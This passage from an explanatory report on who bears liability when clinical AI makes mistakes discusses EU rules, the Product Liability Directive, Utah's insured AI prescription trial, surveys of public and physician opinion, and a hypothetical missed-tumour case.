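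Article 26 sets out the duties of organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by a technology company, summarises them. These organisations must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. They must also keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

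These duties would help to prevent a physician from becoming a moral crumple zone, because a hospital could not put someone untrained in charge of checking. The article requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, but it does not explicitly guarantee them enough time for each image, which the writer in KevinMD considers essential. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a missed cancer. If Maria's tumour is found a year later, a hospital that kept only the minimum may no longer have the log for her scan.

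Hospitals do not yet have to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Even then, the Act imposes fines and does not compensate patients.

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does provide for compensation. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if it was not careless. It cannot use a contract to avoid liability to the patient, so a licence like the one in Alabama would not by itself defeat Maria's claim. The manufacturer's liability to her is also not reduced because someone else, such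 as her physician, contributed to the harm.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. Pulse reports that the MPS wants the UK to take inspiration from this directive.

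Under the directive, however, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a wrong reading is not automatically a defect. Suppose the AI misses 10 of every 100 tumours, while physicians working alone miss 15. The developer can argue that nobody is entitled to expect a system that catches every tumour, and that Maria's was one of the 10. She would have a better case if the system missed far more tumours in women like her than the developer had stated.

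### Utah's insured prescriptions

In these schemes, a clinician makes the decision. In January 2026, Utah began a trial with the health technology company Doctronic in which an AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a physician deciding each renewal. The company carries malpractice insurance for the system.

The trial departs from the AMA's position, adopted as policy in June 2026, that AI should be an assistive tool under physician oversight and not an autonomous decision-maker.

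Utah's approach avoids making a nominal supervisor pay for decisions they did not make. But insurance only ensures that money is available, and someone still has to decide when the company owes it. Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with that of other competent doctors. For an AI, this could mean asking whether a competent physician would have renewed the prescription or whether the company tested the system properly, and the two tests could give different results.

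The Utah arrangement also resembles List's proposal that an autonomous system in a high-stakes setting should have someone who can be held responsible for it. The arrangement does not make the AI a moral agent, because the company holds the insurance, and an insurer can cover a company's machine without assuming the machine did anything wrong.

Renewals are a relatively easy case for such an arrangement because a physician has already prescribed the drug. If a hospital in a similar trial let an AI clear mammograms on its own, Maria's claim would be against the company from the start, and she would not have to show that a physician had been careless. But she would have lost a human check that might have found the tumour, and she might reasonably prefer to have had that check.

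### Maria's missed tumour under each scheme

The table shows who would bear responsibility for Maria's case. The Utah entry is for a hypothetical version of the case in which the AI read her scan without a physician. The last row gives the German respondents' ratings, on the 0-to-6 scale, when the physician followed the AI's wrong advice.

| Scheme | Physician | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
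| English law | Liable if careless | Usually pays for its physician's carelessness | Liable for a defect, if the AI counts as a product |
| MPS proposal | Liable if careless | Usually pays for its physician's carelessness | Liable for a defect |
| AMA policy | Protected if the AI was used as intended | Responsible if it required the AI | Liable for a defect |
| EU rules | Depends on national law | Must assign competent overseers; compensation depends on national law | Liable for a defect |
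| Utah's approach | Not involved | Not involved | Carries malpractice insurance |
| German respondents | About 5 | 3.19 | 3.56 |

If the physician was careless and the AI was defective, the MPS proposal, under which both the physician and the developer are liable, comes closest to the public's view. The AMA's policy differs most from the public's view, because the public considered the physician the most responsible party and the AMA would often protect the physician.

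The larger difference appears when the physician was careful and the AI was wrong about Maria but not defective. Under English law and the MPS proposal, she would probably get nothing. EU product law would not help her either. Under the AMA's policy, she might have a claim against the hospital if it had required the physician to use the AI, because that part of the policy concerns harmful errors in general. German respondents saw several people as responsible. They did not know whether the physician had been careful or whether the AI was defective, and might have given lower ratings if they had known.

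Maria's case differs somewhat from the responsibility gap that Matthias describes, because people may have had plenty of control over the AI and used it well. The developer tested the system, the hospital trained its staff, and the physician examined the image, but any detection method misses some tumours. No one is required to compensate Maria, but a fund that paid patients regardless of fault could do so.

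### What the public and physicians said in 2021

*Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (Khullar, Casalino and colleagues, 2021) surveyed American adults and physicians about who should be liable for an error in care that involved AI. Among the public, 66.0% said the physician should be, compared with 57.3% of physicians. Physicians were more likely than the public to hold the vendor liable (43.8% against 32.9%), and also the health care organisation (29.2% against 22.6%).

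A majority of each group held the physician liable, even though physicians had an obvious interest in answering otherwise. The AMA's current policy is thus more protective of physicians than most of them seemed to be in 2021. They may have changed their minds as AI spread, or been thinking of careless use, which the policy does not necessarily excuse.

The public may also have named vendors less often because, like the health workers in Uttar Pradesh, they knew little about what vendors do. German respondents, whose questionnaire listed the developers, held them more responsible than anyone except the physician. The two surveys differ too much to show that public opinion has changed.

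Newer surveys mostly cover different questions from the 2021 survey. In the British surveys of parents and of young people, most respondents held the hospital responsible, but the questions concerned AI that it used without human supervision. KFF reports new polling in which more adults were open to health uses of AI if a human does a final review. The AMA's 2026 survey shows that physicians want clear rules on liability, but not which rules they want. Repeating the 2021 survey with the same wording would be more informative than any of these.

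### Whether the law should follow lay intuitions

In the United States, lay intuitions about responsibility already affect liability, because jurors decide malpractice cases that go to trial and lawyers settle others with a jury in mind. These intuitions will continue to affect liability if legislatures ignore them. In Germany and the UK, judges usually decide these cases, so legislators can more easily depart from public opinion, though they still need voters' support.

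A democratic argument for following the public's view is that people who use a health service should have some say in who answers for its mistakes. They have said fairly consistently that a human should. KFF's polling gives this argument some practical weight. If people accept AI because a human makes the final check, they may feel deceived to learn that the law protects that human from the consequences of checking badly. California has enacted a law that treats the check as substantive, requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians using clinical AI keep their independent judgment.

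The public's judgments of responsibility depend partly on things that should not matter. Mock jurors judge the physician knowing that the tumour or bleed was there, which the physician did not know. Drone supervisors felt more responsible when they had several options, even though no option could have saved the drone. Answers also change with the parties listed on the questionnaire, but a rule for allocating responsibility should not depend on whether a researcher listed the developer.

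The law can correct such errors without forbidding people to blame the physician. A court can hear how often the system was wrong, how long the physician had for each image, and whether the hospital allowed staff to overrule the system. When mock jurors learned an AI's error rate, fewer of them found against the radiologist, at least in the case of the missed bleed. Such evidence lets jurors apply a standard most people already accept, that nobody is to blame for what they could not have prevented. The AMA's demand that vendors disclose performance data could therefore help a physician in court more than its demand for protection, and it would not weaken a patient's good claim.

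Lay ratings are less useful for deciding how much each party should pay. The experiments suggest that blame is not a fixed sum, so people can consider both the physician and the developer highly responsible. But if Maria loses €100,000, the payments should total €100,000. Respondents were not asked to divide compensation, so ratings of 5 for the physician and 3.56 for the developer do not imply that they should pay in that proportion.

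The AI's own rating of 2.72 is even harder to translate into money, because the AI has none and someone else would have to pay any share a court assigned to it. Mock jurors who had to reassign an AI's share often gave it to the victim and the user. A legislature that wants the company to pay instead has to write that into the law. It can do so whether or not the public believes a machine can be blamed, because liability without fault does not require blame.
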